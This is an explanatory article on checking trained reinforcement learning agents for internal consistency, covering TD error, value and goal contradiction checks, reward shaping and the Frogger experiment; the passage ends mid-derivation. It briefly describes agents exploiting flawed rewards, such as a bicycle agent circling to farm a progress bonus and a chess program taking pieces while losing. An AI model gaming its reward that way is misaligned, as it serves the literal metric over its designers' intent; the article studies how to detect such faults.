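# Checking trained reinforcement learning agents for internal consistency to find unexpected behaviour

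## What does it mean for an agent to be consistent with itself?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in some environment (a game, a simulated robot, a factory process), receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself so that its later actions bring more reward. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training determines how the agent ranks its actions but does not preserve the reasons for the ranking. Training does leave records of the situations the agent met, the rewards it received, the actions it took, and its predictions of future reward. A consistency check compares two such records and flags where they disagree, in the hope that some of these disagreements point to behaviour nobody intended.

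### A maze of three squares

We can define the terms with a very small maze, adapted from an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024). The maze has three squares in a column, with a door at each end. The agent starts in the top square and can move up or down. Leaving by either door ends the run. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom door and 0 for every other move.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the square the agent occupies. The observation is what the agent's sensors detect, which may be less than the full state. An agent that can read a number painted on the floor observes the full state, but one that senses only a wall to its left and right receives the same observation in all three squares. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action.

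The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, an agent in the bottom square that steps out of the door earns a return of 1. The best possible return is 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the top square. An agent does not start with these numbers and has to estimate them. Q(s,a) is its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its estimate of the return from state s. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a), V(s) equals that highest value.

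In Murphy's example, every Q starts at zero. On the first run, the agent wanders until it steps out of the bottom door, and it records a value of 1 for that move. On the second run, the move down from the middle square gets 0.9 because it leads to a square that now has a value. On the third run, the move from the top square gets 0.81. The values spread back from the exit by one square per run. This algorithm, called Q-learning, learns from moving through the maze and doesn't need a map of it.

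The finished numbers fit together in a particular way. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the value expected of the state that follows:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γ·V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman relation, which Sutton and Barto (2018) call a "consistency condition" in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. In one exercise, the reader checks it by hand for an agent that moves at random in a grid of 25 squares, with γ at 0.9. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. The moves to them give no reward, so the centre's value should be 0.9 times 0.75, or 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

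The agent in that grid performs badly because it moves at random and bumps into walls. Its values are still consistent, because they correctly predict the expected return from moving at random. The Bellman relation holds for the true values of any policy, good or bad.

Consistency is informative about competence only if the policy also picks the action that is best according to the agent's own values. Murphy shows this with policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing the current policy's values and switching to the actions that are best under those values. It stops when switching would change nothing, and the policy is then optimal. In a strict sense, then, an agent is consistent with itself when its values satisfy the Bellman relation in every state and its actions follow from those values. Such an agent earns the highest possible expected return.

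But "optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. If the designer of the three-square maze wanted the agent to leave by the top door but attached the reward to the bottom door by mistake, the trained agent would leave by the bottom door every time and still pass both tests.

Real agents also fall short of the strict standard for ordinary reasons. They face too many states to list, so a neural network approximates the states' values. Murphy notes that TD learning can diverge with a network, although it converges with a table of values under the right conditions. In practice, consistency is a matter of degree, measured on the states the agent visited.

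The yardstick is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which takes the Bellman relation one step at a time:

TD error = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

In the trained maze, moving from the top square to the middle gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. If somebody removes the reward from the bottom door after training, stepping out through it gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The agent learns from this error during training, and monitoring it afterwards can help detect changes like this one.

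So far, we have used one table of values both to predict returns and to choose actions. Many modern systems split these jobs. In an actor-critic design, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes it, the actor selects actions, while the critic estimates their value and passes back the TD error, which is used to improve the actor. In the methods that *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) covers, the actor and critic each have their own adjustable parameters. Nothing guarantees that the two will agree. For example, in the middle square, a critic could value moving down at 0.9 and moving up at 0.73 while the actor still moves up most of the time.

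### Which records can disagree

The training algorithm determines which quantities can be compared. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit for analysing trained agents and sorts algorithms into four families by the data they provide. Policy-gradient methods supply a probability for each action, and value-based methods supply V or Q. Model-based methods learn to predict the next observation and reward. Distributional methods give a spread of possible returns instead of a single figure. Anyone running the agent can log its observations, chosen actions and rewards without access to its internals.

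| Comparison | Data it needs | Agents that provide the data |
|---|---|---|
| Value with reward | Q for every action in a situation, and the average reward each action has brought there | Value-based agents with a Q function, and actor-critic agents whose critic rates actions |
| Value with what happens next | V or Q before and after a step, the reward, and γ | Any agent with a value function; a model-based agent also allows a comparison of predicted and actual observations |
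| Action with value | The chosen action or the action probabilities, and Q for every action | Actor-critic agents whose critic rates actions; if the critic rates only states, the check also needs a model of where each action leads |
| Sub-goal with intended goal | V, a log of which states followed which, and a list of goals from the designer | Any agent with a value function, plus a person who can write the list |
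| Action with earlier action | Logged observations and actions, and a rule for when two situations count as the same | Any agent |

The action-with-value row leaves out plain Q-learning agents because they choose the action with the highest value in their Q table, so their actions always match their values except when they deliberately move at random.

Only the comparison of sub-goals with intended goals uses knowledge from outside the agent. The other checks are internal and use only the agent's own records and learned functions. Sequeira and Gervasio made this distinction in 2020, when they described contradictions as conflicts with "internal/external expectations". Of their two contradiction flags, contradictory values is internal because it compares action values with rewards, while contradictory goals is external because it compares sub-goals with the designer's list.

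The maze with the misplaced reward shows how the outside knowledge helps. In these checks, a sub-goal is a state valued at least as highly as every state observed to follow it. The bottom square qualifies because its value is 1, compared with 0.9 for the middle square and 0 for the ended run. But the designer listed the top square. Comparing the two reveals the mistake, which the agent's values alone could not. This check requires someone to write the list, and it is only as reliable as that list.

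A different weakness of internal checks is that records may disagree for good reasons. In the top square of the original maze, neither move gives an immediate reward, yet one has a value of 0.81 and the other a value of 0. Agents learn values to capture this kind of difference, because values also reflect rewards that have not arrived yet.

The timing of the logging also matters. Sequeira and Gervasio note that records from training preserve the difficulties the agent met while learning, while records from after training give a truer picture of its final policy. A large prediction error in a training log may reflect a problem the agent has since overcome.

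### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The word "unexpected" can describe events unlike the agent's own predictions, situations unlike its training experience, or behaviour unlike what its designer wanted, and each can occur without the others.

A mismatch with the agent's predictions shows up as a TD error, which *IXDRL* calls incongruity. Sequeira and Gervasio say it can occur when the reward is random or very different from the one in training. Randomness alone is harmless. For example, if the bottom door gave a reward of 2 on half the runs and nothing on the rest, a perfectly trained agent would value that exit at 1 and be off by 1 every time.

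Poor sensors have a similar effect. The agent that senses only walls must assign the same value, v, to all three squares. Moving down from the top square gives a TD error of 0.9v − v, or −0.1v, and stepping out of the bottom door gives 1 − v. No value of v makes both errors zero. "Always move down" is still the right policy, and the agent can follow it perfectly even though its predictions keep failing.

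In the 2020 experiments, the agent that performed worst also had the lowest mean prediction error. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents on a version of Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river to reach lilypads. One agent had well-tuned settings, one saw cars from too far away, and one received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, where the others received 200. The well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average and had the highest mean prediction error, at 270. The far-sighted agent reached level 2.0 with an error of 196. The agent with the larger river penalty never got past the first level, and its error was 30. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that the better agents met situations where the right action separated a very high reward from a very low one. They attribute the third agent's smaller number of outlying errors to its starting values, which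 were all zero, while the other two agents began training with every value at 5,000. That difference alone could shift the averages, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but low prediction error was not a sign of good performance in this experiment.

Unfamiliar situations are easy to find by counting visits. Like a wrong prediction, an unfamiliar situation is not in itself a failure. Sequeira and Gervasio observe that an agent learning a maze may come across corners that are hard to reach and irrelevant to getting out, and these will remain rarely visited. Other situations are rare because the agent learned to avoid them, as a game-playing agent avoids whatever killed it. Value estimates for rare situations do rest on little data. In Frogger, agents with fewer rarely visited situations also performed better. The well-tuned agent had 8, the far-sighted agent had 20, and the agent with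 the river penalty had 35. But the river-penalty agent's count mostly reflects how quickly it learned to keep off the logs, and an agent that rightly avoided something dangerous would accumulate rare situations in the same way.

Behaviour that the designer did not want is a failure in itself, because the agent is meant to serve the designer's purpose. It can occur without the other two kinds of surprise, prediction errors and unfamiliar situations. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Such a program could lose while accurately predicting its rewards in positions it has seen many times. An agent can also go wrong under a correct reward, by learning a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training (goal misgeneralization). Prediction errors and unfamiliarity are still worth measuring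 because they can be computed directly from the logs, without specifying what the designer wanted, and they sometimes accompany a real fault.

### Where the idea came from

The framework behind these checks was designed to explain agents' behaviour. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, a workshop paper from the research institute SRI International, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed searching an agent's history for moments worth showing to a person. Those moments would help convey the agent's strategy, justify its decisions, reveal its learned preferences and goals, and identify where it might need human advice. They called the analysis introspection and divided it into three levels, which the 2020 paper describes in detail.

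At the task level, the analysis covers the environment as the agent experienced it. It uses the logs to estimate each action's average reward and how often the action led to each next situation, then identifies rewards that are unusually high or low and outcomes that are hard to predict.

The interaction level concerns the agent's own behaviour, namely which situations it visited often, rarely or only long ago, where its values are extreme, where its predictions were poor, and how evenly it spread its choices. The measure of evenness is the entropy of the action frequencies divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if the agent always makes the same move in a given situation and 1 if it makes every move equally often.

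The meta-analysis level combines results from the other two. It uses values and observed transitions to identify sub-goals, then searches the transitions for the most likely routes to them. It also includes the contradiction checks. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) adopted all three levels and let users ask why the agent chose an action or why it did not choose another.

In this setting, the expectations that mattered were those of an onlooker. Sequeira and Gervasio said they flagged contradictory goals to avoid surprising the user, since surprise can erode trust. Conflicts between values and rewards served a similar purpose. They marked moments when an onlooker would expect the high-reward action but see the agent take another, and the system could then explain that the chosen action led to a sub-goal.

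## When do an agent's values contradict its rewards or its intended goals?

Sequeira and Gervasio describe their two contradiction checks in an appendix to the 2020 paper. The value check compares action values with immediate rewards, and the goal check compares sub-goals with the designer's list. Both are simple enough to work through by hand, and a small example shows a basic weakness in the value check, which can flag an agent that has correctly learned to wait for a larger reward.

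### How the value check works

The check needs two numbers for every action in a situation. One is its Q-value. The other is the average reward that has immediately followed the action, which the agent can keep as a running average. The check then goes through four steps in each situation:

1. Convert the average rewards into shares that add up to 1, and do the same with the Q-values.
2. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.
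3. Flag the situation if the distance is above a threshold.
4. Find the actions that contribute most to the distance.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let p be an action's share of the rewards, q its share of the values, and m the average of p and q. The action contributes

½ · p · log₂(p/m) + ½ · q · log₂(q/m)

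and the divergence is the sum of these contributions over all actions. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in its starting state. Action a gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Action b gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of 30 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

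| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 8 | 2 |
| Value | 8 | 32 |
| Share of rewards | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of values | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average share is 0.5 for both actions. Each action contributes about 0.14, so the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The agent correctly prefers b, because it brings in 32 instead of 8.

Since a and b contribute equally, the fourth step doesn't single out either of them. The direction of the change is more useful. Action b has a small share of the rewards and a large share of the values, so it is the action that would puzzle an onlooker. The contributions become more informative when there are more actions. If a third action, c, gave a reward of 2.5 now and 7.5 later, it would have a share of 0.2 in both rows. It would contribute nothing, while a and b would contribute 0.11 each, so anyone investigating the flag could ignore c.

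Whether 0.28 counts as a contradiction depends on the threshold. Sequeira and Gervasio don't state the threshold they used, although they list thresholds for many of their other measures.

### Why delayed rewards cause false alarms

The example is invented, and its figures come from the definitions, not from an experiment, but many real tasks have the same structure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes delayed and sparse rewards as common in practice, and gives the example of a robot arm that registers success only after reaching for an object, grasping it and putting it in place. An agent that learns such a task has to assign high values to actions that bring no immediate reward.

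Delaying reward can raise the divergence without changing the agent's preferences. Suppose action b gives a reward of 0 and then 32, instead of 2 and then 30. Actions a and b still have values of 8 and 32, and b is still the right choice. But a now has all of the immediate reward, so the divergence rises from 0.28 to 0.61.

The discount factor has a similar effect, because it determines how much the delayed reward counts. In the original example, b is worth 2 + 30γ:

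| γ | Value of a | Value of b | Better action | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | a | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | tie | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 | b | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 29 | b | 0.26 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | b | 0.28 |

When γ is 0, the return is just the next reward. An agent with accurate values then has the same numbers in both rows, and the divergence is zero in every situation. As γ rises, the agent gives more weight to later rewards and the score goes up. The designer chooses γ, so the check partly measures a setting in the training program.

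The check can also miss a real fault. An agent that should maximise the undiscounted return may never have learned about the payment of 30, perhaps because it hardly ever tried b. It then values b at 2, picks a, and loses 24 points every time. Its values match its immediate rewards exactly, so it scores 0 and passes the check, even though the check flags the agent that chooses correctly.

This is less of a problem for Sequeira and Gervasio's purpose, which was to find moments when an onlooker would expect one action and see another. An agent that gives up 8 points for 2 is a good example, and the system could then explain that b leads to a sub-goal. The flag is a false alarm only if somebody reads it as evidence of a fault. The TD error avoids this problem because it includes the value of the next state. For action b, it is 2 + 30 − 32 = 0.

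### Negative rewards and the choice of normalisation

Dividing each number by the total has given sensible shares so far because every reward was positive, but many tasks also have penalties. If we subtract 10 from both rewards in the starting state, a gives −2, and b gives −8 and then 30. This doesn't change the agent's decision, because b's value is still 24 higher than a's. But the reward shares are now 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, so the action with the larger penalty gets the larger share. The values are −2 and 22, which give shares of −0.1 and 1.1, neither of which can be a probability.

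Sequeira and Gervasio say they normalise the values and rewards, but don't specify how they handle negative numbers. There are at least two obvious options, and they give very different scores.

One method is to subtract the smallest number in each row before dividing. The rewards become 6 and 0, the values become 0 and 24, and the divergence is 1, the highest possible. With two actions, this method can only produce 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the rewards and values rank the actions in the same order. If the two numbers in a row are tied, the shares are undefined.

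The other is the softmax function, which exponentiates each number before dividing. It can handle negative numbers but needs a temperature, which controls how strongly differences between the numbers affect the shares. In our example, the divergence is 0.99 at a temperature of 1, 0.27 at 10, and 0.004 at 100. Sequeira and Gervasio use such distributions elsewhere in the paper to compare survey answers with game results, but do not say whether they used them here.

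Each method is also sensitive to reward changes that don't affect the agent's choice. Doubling every reward changes softmax shares at a fixed temperature but not simple shares. Adding the same amount to both rewards in the starting state changes simple shares but not softmax shares. And if no action brings any immediate reward, as in most of the robot arm's task, simple division divides zero by zero. Giving every action an equal share of the reward would avoid the error, but the check would then measure only how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others.

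A threshold therefore has no fixed meaning without a stated normalisation. Two people who normalise values differently could check the same agent with the same threshold and get entirely different lists of contradictions.

### How reward shaping changes the score

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during training to guide an agent towards a distant goal. These rewards can lead to unintended behaviour. Bahrpeyma recalls a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that received a bonus for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching its destination.

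That failure motivated a result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one form of shaping never changes which policy is optimal. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential and written Φ(s), and adds the following reward to each step:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the (discounted) potential of a state when it enters and gives that potential back when it leaves. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect. They don't fully cancel if an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. An agent that rides in circles gains nothing from this kind of shaping, because it loses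 on one part of the circle what it gained on another.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, state the effect on the optimal values:

Q*_shaped(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the agent ranks the actions as before. The immediate rewards don't all change by the same amount, because each action's extra reward depends on the potential of the state it leads to. The value check compares rewards with values, so shaping can change its score.

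We can see this in our example by varying the second state's potential while keeping the starting state's at zero. The values of a and b stay at 8 and 32.

| Potential of the second state | b's first payment | b's second payment | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 32 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 2 | 30 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The same task, with the same optimal policy, can score from 0 to 0.61. These figures are again calculated, not measured. The first row is the earlier case where the reward arrives late, which is a form of potential-based shaping.

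Zou and colleagues show that the optimal value function is the best potential for speeding up learning. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent finds out at once whether it has made a mistake. The shaped reward for each action also equals its shaped value. Zou and colleagues don't discuss the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it follows that a perfectly trained agent would show no contradictions, as long as its rewards and values are normalised in the same way. The score could therefore be low because the designer provided very helpful rewards, or high because the designer rewarded the agent only at the end.

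With shaping, it also matters which rewards the log records. As Bahrpeyma explains, the agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the extra reward, while the designer judges it on the task reward alone. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 7, so that the learned values of a and b are 1 and 25. Comparing these with the unshaped rewards of 8 and 2 gives a divergence of 0.50. Comparing unshaped values with unshaped rewards gives 0.28, so mixing the two reward functions adds 0.22.

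Extra rewards that change during training complicate matters further. Bahrpeyma's example is exploration bonuses, which usually shrink as states become familiar. A running average would blend the large early bonuses with the small later ones and match neither. If the potential is fixed and known, though, a simple remedy is to log the task reward separately and add Φ(s) back to each learned value before running the check.

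### How the goal check works

The goal check uses the log to find the agent's sub-goals. A sub-goal is a local maximum of V, meaning that no state that has followed it in the log has a higher value. The check flags any sub-goals that aren't on the designer's list. A user can watch what the agent does in a flagged situation, or ask whether a likely route leads from there to a goal on the list.

With γ at 0.9, the second state in our example has a value of 30 and the starting state has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 30, or 29. The second state is therefore a sub-goal and the starting state isn't, which fits the intuition that the agent heads for the second state to collect the reward of 30.

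That intuition depends on the rewards along the way being small. If b's first payment were 4 instead of 2, the starting state would be worth 31 and would count as a sub-goal too. In general, if an agent's best action reliably leads from s to s′, then V(s) = r + γ·V(s′), and s can be a local maximum only if

r ≥ (1 − γ)·V(s′)

Even a small reward can satisfy this condition when there is little or no discounting. An agent that collects points all along its route could have a sub-goal at almost every step, and any sensible list of intended goals would omit most of them. The check works best when ordinary steps give a small negative reward and the large rewards come at the goals.

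Gaps in the log can also produce sub-goals, because a state that the agent has left only once is compared with only one successor. Ties count as well, so every state in a region of equal values is a local maximum. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that maxima and minima become indistinguishable if all the values are high.

Whatever the task, the state with the highest value in the log is always a local maximum, so every agent has at least one sub-goal. If that state is missing from the list of goals, the agent will always raise at least one flag. The value check lacks this guarantee. The circling bicycle, for example, would probably be flagged as long as the destination was the only goal on the list and the highest-valued state was somewhere on the circle.

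Potential-based shaping can disturb this check too, because it subtracts Φ(s) from V(s) and the potential differs from state to state. If the second state has a potential of 10 and the starting state has a potential of zero, the second state's value drops to 20 while the starting state's stays at 29, so the starting state becomes a sub-goal. With the ideal potential described by Zou and colleagues, every state has a value of zero, so every state ties with its successors and counts as a sub-goal. This shaping stops the value check from flagging anything, but it would make the goal check flag every state not on the list. Adding the potential back to the values solves this problem as well.

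### The Frogger experiment

Sequeira and Gervasio ran both checks on the three Frogger agents from their 2020 study. The player moves one frog at a time up the screen, across a road, a strip of grass and a river, which the frog crosses by jumping on logs. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and 100 moves per level, and loses a life by running out of moves, being hit by a car, jumping into the water or drifting off-screen on a log.

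The agents could move up, down, left or right. They saw only what was in each of these four directions: nothing, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. They earned 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad and lost 1 point for each step. Losing a life normally deducted 200 points, but losing the last life deducted 300.

Sequeira and Gervasio call the well-tuned agent "optimized", the far-sighted agent "high-vision", and the agent with the larger river penalty "fear-water". The high-vision agent simulates badly calibrated sensors, and the fear-water agent simulates a badly designed reward. Each agent trained with Q-learning for 2,000 games and then played another 2,000 with almost no exploration. The performance figures below come from the second set of games, and the other counts come from all 4,000.

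| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it sees cars in its own lane (pixels) | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Distance at which it sees cars in adjacent lanes (pixels) | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Penalty for dying in the river | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Starting value of every action | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
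| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Different situations encountered | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Mean prediction error | 270 | 196 | 30 |
| Contradictory values | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Sub-goals | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Contradictory goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The fear-water agent never completed a level and lost all three lives in every test game. Yet it had the fewest contradictory values and the lowest mean prediction error. Ranking the agents by these two internal measures alone, with lower scores counted as better, would have put it first.

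The fear-water agent had fewer contradictory values partly because it encountered fewer situations. Dividing by the number of situations gives rates of 2.3% for the optimized agent, 1.8% for the high-vision agent and 0.5% for the fear-water agent. The gap between the optimized and fear-water agents shrinks from a factor of 8 to about 4.5, but the order of the three agents stays the same.

Delayed reward plausibly explains the rest. The optimized agent learned to jump onto logs, which loses a point immediately and risks drowning but leads to 5,000 points a few moves later, the same structure as action b. The fear-water agent never reached a lilypad in its test games. On the riverbank, its immediate penalties and its values both favour staying out of the water. Sequeira and Gervasio report how many contradictions they found but not where, so this explanation remains a guess. They do remark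 that monotonous behaviour may not produce the variation in the numbers that their measures rely on, which gives the explanation some support.

The goal check gave a much clearer result for the fear-water agent. Sequeira and Gervasio counted a sub-goal as acceptable if there was a lilypad directly ahead of the frog, rather than listing individual states. All the sub-goals of the optimized and high-vision agents met this condition, but none of the fear-water agent's three did. Its most valued situation had water ahead, a car behind, nothing to the right and the edge of the screen to the left. This matches its usual behaviour of crossing the road on the right, moving left to avoid the cars, and going no further.

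The designers would already have known from the agent's scores that something was wrong, but the goal check helps locate the problem. An agent that never completes a level might be unable to cross the road or to time its jumps, but a favourite spot beside the river suggests that it isn't trying to cross.

The high-vision agent passed the goal check because it had the right goals, even though it reached less than half the optimized agent's mean level. Because it could see cars from far away, it crossed the road very cautiously and lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves. A list of goals can't reveal this kind of fault, since it doesn't show how well the agent achieves them. The value check didn't help either, as 7 contradictions are hardly different from 8. Another measure in the same framework did separate this agent from the others. The high-vision agent had 20 combinations of situation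 and action whose outcome was hard to predict, compared with 9 for the optimized agent and 5 for the fear-water agent. Some of these occurred near the left edge of the road, where the agent couldn't see cars about to enter the lane above.

### Was the fear-water agent right to fear the water?

The fear-water agent may not simply be doing what a bad reward encouraged. A frog earns 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad and loses 10,000 for drowning, so crossing the river gains points overall if more than two frogs get home for every one that drowns.

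The optimized agent did much better than that. It reached level 4.6 on average, so it completed about 3.6 levels per game and delivered roughly 14,400 frogs over 2,000 games. It lost 2,395 lives in the river, about one for every six frogs delivered. The fear-water agent had the same observations and moves available. If it had learned to play as well, it could have earned far more by crossing, even with its larger penalty. This estimate is rough and ignores discounting and the game's other penalties, but the margin is wide.

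So the agent's policy was probably poor even by its own reward. Its low prediction error didn't reveal this, because an agent that stays away from the river collects almost no new evidence about what would happen if it crossed. The Bellman relation guarantees an optimal policy only if it holds in every state, including those the agent avoids, but prediction error averaged over a log mostly reflects the states it visits.

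Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately made this outcome more likely. They started all the fear-water agent's values at zero so that it wouldn't discover the lilypads through exploration alone. The other two agents' values started high, which encourages exploration because the value of an action tends to fall once the agent tries it, leaving untried actions with higher values.

### How much weight can the counts bear?

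The different starting values are the most serious problem with the comparison, because they could have affected the contradiction counts directly. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that choosing an agent's initial Q-values has the same effect on its learning as giving it potential-based shaping rewards. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two learners with the same sequence of experiences. One starts from Q₀(s,a) and receives shaping rewards based on the potential Φ, while the other starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) without them. Their Q-values change by the same amount at every update.

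In Frogger, the optimized and high-vision agents therefore learned as if they had started from zero and received an extra penalty of 5,000 × (1 − γ) on every step that didn't end the game. The fear-water agent received no such penalty, so the three agents' effective training rewards differed in a way that had nothing to do with eyesight or the river.

Experience eventually replaces the starting values of actions that an agent tries often, but those of rarely tried actions can persist. If the optimized agent never tried an action in some situation, that action would still have a value of 5,000, with no reward on record to compare it with. The fear-water agent would have a value of 0 for the same action. Some of the 8 and 7 contradictory values could be leftover starting values. Sequeira and Gervasio note that without the optimistic start the world was "less interesting" from the fear-water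 agent's perspective.

The choice of normalisation may matter just as much. In Frogger, the average reward for most moves must be negative, because each step loses a point and only reaching a lilypad gives a positive reward. When all the averages are negative, dividing each by their sum would give the largest share to the most heavily penalised action. Without knowing the normalisation and the threshold, readers can't tell from the paper how robust the counts of 8, 7 and 1 are.

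The experiment is also small, covering one game and three agents, each of which Sequeira and Gervasio built to have a known strength or fault. The counts have no error bars, so it isn't clear how much they would vary if the agents were retrained from scratch. Sequeira and Gervasio also knew which agent they had designed to fail when they wrote the rule for acceptable goals, although this probably made little difference because "a lilypad directly ahead" is such an obvious goal for Frogger. The user study on the same agents left out both contradiction checks, so it provides no evidence on whether the flags help people.

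I trust the goal result more than the value result. The goal check found that all three sub-goals were wrong, in a place that matches how the agent behaved, and its result doesn't depend on a normalisation or a divergence threshold. The ranking by contradictory values could change if somebody repeated the experiment with equal starting values. The two-action example would still show that an agent can seem to contradict its rewards because it is waiting for a larger one, and can seem consistent because it hasn't learned about that larger reward.

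## Does what happens next match the agent's predictions?

Unlike the contradictory-values check, the temporal-difference (TD) error depends on where an action leads. It is positive when a step turns out better than the agent's value function predicted and negative when worse. Anyone with access to that function can compute the error while the agent runs, as long as the reward is still available.

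### The TD error as an alarm

The incongruity measure in Sequeira and Gervasio's IxDRL toolkit is the TD error divided by the range of rewards observed in the task:

incongruity = [ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ] / (highest reward − lowest reward)

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) had already used the same formula on a single game, StarCraft II, in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

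Suppose a robot earns 2 points for collecting a parcel and 10 points for delivering it, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, the state after collection has a value of 10, and the starting state has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The rewards span 8 points. The table shows a normal run and two runs with a surprise.

| Run | TD error at collection | TD error at delivery | Incongruity at each step |
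|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0, 0 |
| The customer pays only 6 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = 0 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 0, −0.5 |
| The parcel turns out to be damaged, and the robot has learned that damaged parcels pay 5 | 2 + 0.9 × 5 − 11 = −4.5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | −0.56, 0 |

The error appears at the step where the robot observes the problem. With the damaged parcel, that is one step before the robot loses any reward, because the value of the new state already reflects the lower payment. The customer and the condition of the parcel caused the surprises, and the robot did nothing wrong in either run.

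Dividing by the reward range is meant to make tasks comparable, but the range of single rewards can be much smaller than the range of values. If a walking robot earns between 0 and 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, its values can reach 100. A fall that ends the episode could then give an incongruity near −100, although Sequeira and Gervasio intend all their measures to lie between −1 and 1. By contrast, a single very large reward widens the range and shrinks every other error.

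Sequeira and Gervasio measured incongruity in three agents, over 1,000 runs each. The first controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and was reliable, with a mean total reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of 105. The second played Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a bouncing ball, and was erratic, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 143. The third commanded an army in a custom StarCraft II battle and achieved its main objective in only 36% of its games. Despite these differences, mean incongruity was close to zero for all three agents, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to the absence of random rewards.

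The StarCraft II agent showed high incongruity when it received Banshees (aircraft that can fly over obstacles) or when the enemy received reinforcements. Both events depended partly on chance, since enemy reinforcements arrived at a random time in some games and capturing a building didn't always bring the agent new units. High incongruity marked real turning points in the battle, but these came from chance rather than the agent's mistakes. Sequeira and Gervasio didn't plant any faults in their agents, so the experiment doesn't measure how many faults incongruity would catch.

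### What the errors add up to

Individual errors can be large even when their mean is near zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. Let δₜ be the TD error at step t, counting from 0, and rₜ the reward at that step. To find exactly what remains after the errors cancel, we multiply each one by γᵗ and add them up over T steps.

Each error contains the discounted value of the next state with a plus sign and the value of the current state with a minus sign. The next state at one step is the current state at the following step, so these terms cancel in pairs. Only the rewards and the first and last values remain:

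Σ γᵗ·δₜ = Σ γᵗ·rₜ + γᵀ·V(s_T) − V(s₀)

If the episode has ended, the last value is zero, which leaves:

Σ γᵗ·δₜ = actual return − predicted return

The robot's two bad runs confirm this. When the customer pays 6, the discounted errors add up to 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. The actual return is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, which is 3.6 less than the predicted 11. With the damaged parcel, the errors add up to −4.5, and the return is 6.5.

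The total therefore measures how wrong the agent's first prediction was, while the individual errors show when the prediction failed. Neither measures how well the agent performs, because value estimates can be accurate for a bad policy. The Breakout agent could miss many bricks and still have a mean incongruity near zero if it predicted those misses.

The result depends on logging the episode to its end. Suppose the log stops early, every TD error in it is zero, and all the values are correct. Now add c/γᵗ to the value of the state at step t, where c is any number. The TD error at that step changes by

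γ · c/γᵗ⁺¹ − c/γᵗ = 0

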